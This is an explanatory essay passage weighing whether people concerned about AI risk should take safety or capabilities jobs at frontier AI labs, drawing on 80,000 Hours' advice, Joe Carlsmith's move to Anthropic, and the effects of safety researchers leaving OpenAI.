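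The first reason is a prediction about research that nobody has done yet. RLHF is a good example of the second reason. For the third, Ellen relayed an unconfirmed, third-hand rumour that Google was making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their time preparing Gemini for release.

The last reason has some support. When Jan Leike moved to Anthropic to do much the same job as at OpenAI, Fortune (2024) suggested that a company's commitment to safety could become increasingly important in hiring. But a lab that recruits people by promising to take safety seriously also has a reason to keep that promise, because those recruits may leave if it doesn't.

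80,000 Hours replied that a lab job, even one outside safety, could be the best career step for some of its readers. Another commenter argued that if a worried researcher turns down a safety job, the lab will hire someone less skilled and less concerned, and its safety team will be only slightly less useful for publicity.

Ellen answered that this treats the choice as one person's decision, whereas if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations all stopped recommending lab jobs, a whole community would notice that the labs had not kept their side of the bargain. Ellen would rather the jobs went to people who were less talented and looked less trustworthy. The two sides are partly answering different questions. One researcher's refusal changes little, but a refusal by most of the field could leave a lab without a credible safety team and, if the research was useful, with more dangerous models.

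They also disagreed about whether insiders would expose wrongdoing. Ellen did not know of any researcher who had blown the whistle on their own lab. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders have since publicly criticised OpenAI, though only after resigning.

Joe Carlsmith accepted much of the critics' case but still left Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in 2025 to join Anthropic and help decide Claude's character and values. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. He thought that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world wouldn't let any of them try.

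He still thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm. A frontier company can study the newest models and share the results, demonstrate dangerous behaviour and support regulation, and he expected Anthropic to do more of this than its rivals. But he did not think his decision depended on that judgement, because a person can do good at a harmful organisation if their own work counteracts the harm. He also addressed the objection that worried people should campaign for a halt to AI development instead, replying that most versions of a halt are meant to allow time for safety research, so somebody has to do the research.

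Carlsmith had less of an answer to the worry that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's best people. They may come to think alike or hesitate to criticise the company, and the whole field suffers if that one company goes wrong. He agreed that this was a real drawback but accepted it because he thought Anthropic was the best place for him to do this particular job. One critic wrote that his essay read like a full justification for not working there, and suggested he help negotiate an international treaty instead.

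### Should worried people take capabilities jobs?

The 11 experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagreed widely about this. Three firmly opposed speeding up capabilities. The others ranged from sceptical by default to confident that one person's effect on capabilities is usually too small to matter much.

Those in favour mostly pointed to skills and influence. One thought that what a junior employee learns at a lab probably does more good than their work does harm, even if faster capabilities progress is quite bad. Another noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more would increase their number by about 0.02%. This expert thought that increase was much less important than having a worried person learn the field and help shape its norms.

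One person in 6,000 may not have much effect on norms either. The argument also works only for individuals, and the expert acknowledged that it doesn't apply to labs and funders. If an adviser used it to persuade 600 readers to take capabilities jobs, they would add 10% to the 6,000. 80,000 Hours doesn't reject such reasoning entirely, but is wary of it because people can use it to justify unethical actions.

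Several experts who were open to capabilities jobs attached conditions. One recommended taking these jobs to learn, but only for people who would stay friends with people who worry about AI risk and keep reading about it, to guard against the gradual change of views described earlier. Another advised against work that makes large models cheaper to train, unless it clearly helps alignment or comes with careful precautions, but told students not to worry about their projects. A third suggested spending at least 95% of working time doing the job well and the rest questioning the company's actions, because criticism carries more weight from a high performer.

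80,000 Hours' advice is now more cautious than its reply to Ellen. Its article *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024) gives its recommendation as "it's complicated". It encourages suitable people to consider safety, security and some governance jobs at labs, but tells readers to avoid most other jobs there, including capabilities research, sales and recruitment, unless they trust the company enough to "feel awesome" about it.

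The guide rejects the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. A lab usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best. If that person would do ten units of work a year and the runner-up eight, accepting the offer adds two units. If the lab is so short of talent that the post would otherwise stay empty, accepting adds all ten.

But 80,000 Hours doesn't assume that faster progress is always worse. If labs slow down while the world's supply of chips keeps growing, a later breakthrough could run on far more computing power and leave people less time to adapt. Ellen objected that the supply grows because labs buy so many chips, so slower labs would also mean fewer chips.

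In the guide, 80,000 Hours says it has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for safety jobs try out for other roles. Anyone who agreed would be lost to safety work without appearing in any count of departures. It also warns that pay can make it hard to leave, especially when it rewards people for staying several years. It advises employees to keep enough savings, and enough friends outside the company, to be able to quit.

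### When the most concerned staff leave

If the people most worried about AI resign from a lab, those who remain are less cautious on average. People in AI safety call this evaporative cooling, because a liquid cools when its fastest molecules escape.

Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 researchers would object to a risky launch. If 15 of them resign and three of their 15 replacements would object, the number of likely objectors falls from 30 to 18. Those 18 have fewer allies, so some of them may also give up and leave.

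Where safety researchers work matters most if safety depends on the least careful lab. Many of the safety researchers who left OpenAI went to Anthropic, which probably made Anthropic more cautious and OpenAI less so. If a catastrophe at either lab would harm everyone, the improvement at Anthropic may not make up for the loss at OpenAI. One of 80,000 Hours' experts similarly argued that the research team most overoptimistic about its own system would determine the outcome.

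How much caution a lab loses also depends on how much influence the leavers had. Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time before reaching "a breaking point", according to Fortune (2025). If even the joint head of Superalignment couldn't change those priorities, a junior researcher who stayed probably couldn't either. But a worried employee can help without changing a company's strategy, for example by reporting a failed test or assisting an outside auditor.

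Researchers can also warn the public by resigning. Lawfare argued that OpenAI's departing safety staff did so, because they were willing to leave perhaps the best place to work on the problem they considered most important. Their departures also helped end OpenAI's threat to take shares from former employees who criticised it.

Resigning as a warning is most effective when the person is well known, and each person can do it only once. An unknown capabilities engineer who resigns may get no attention. The lab would still have to replace them, which could slow its work slightly, but they would lose the chance to object the next time it plans something dangerous.
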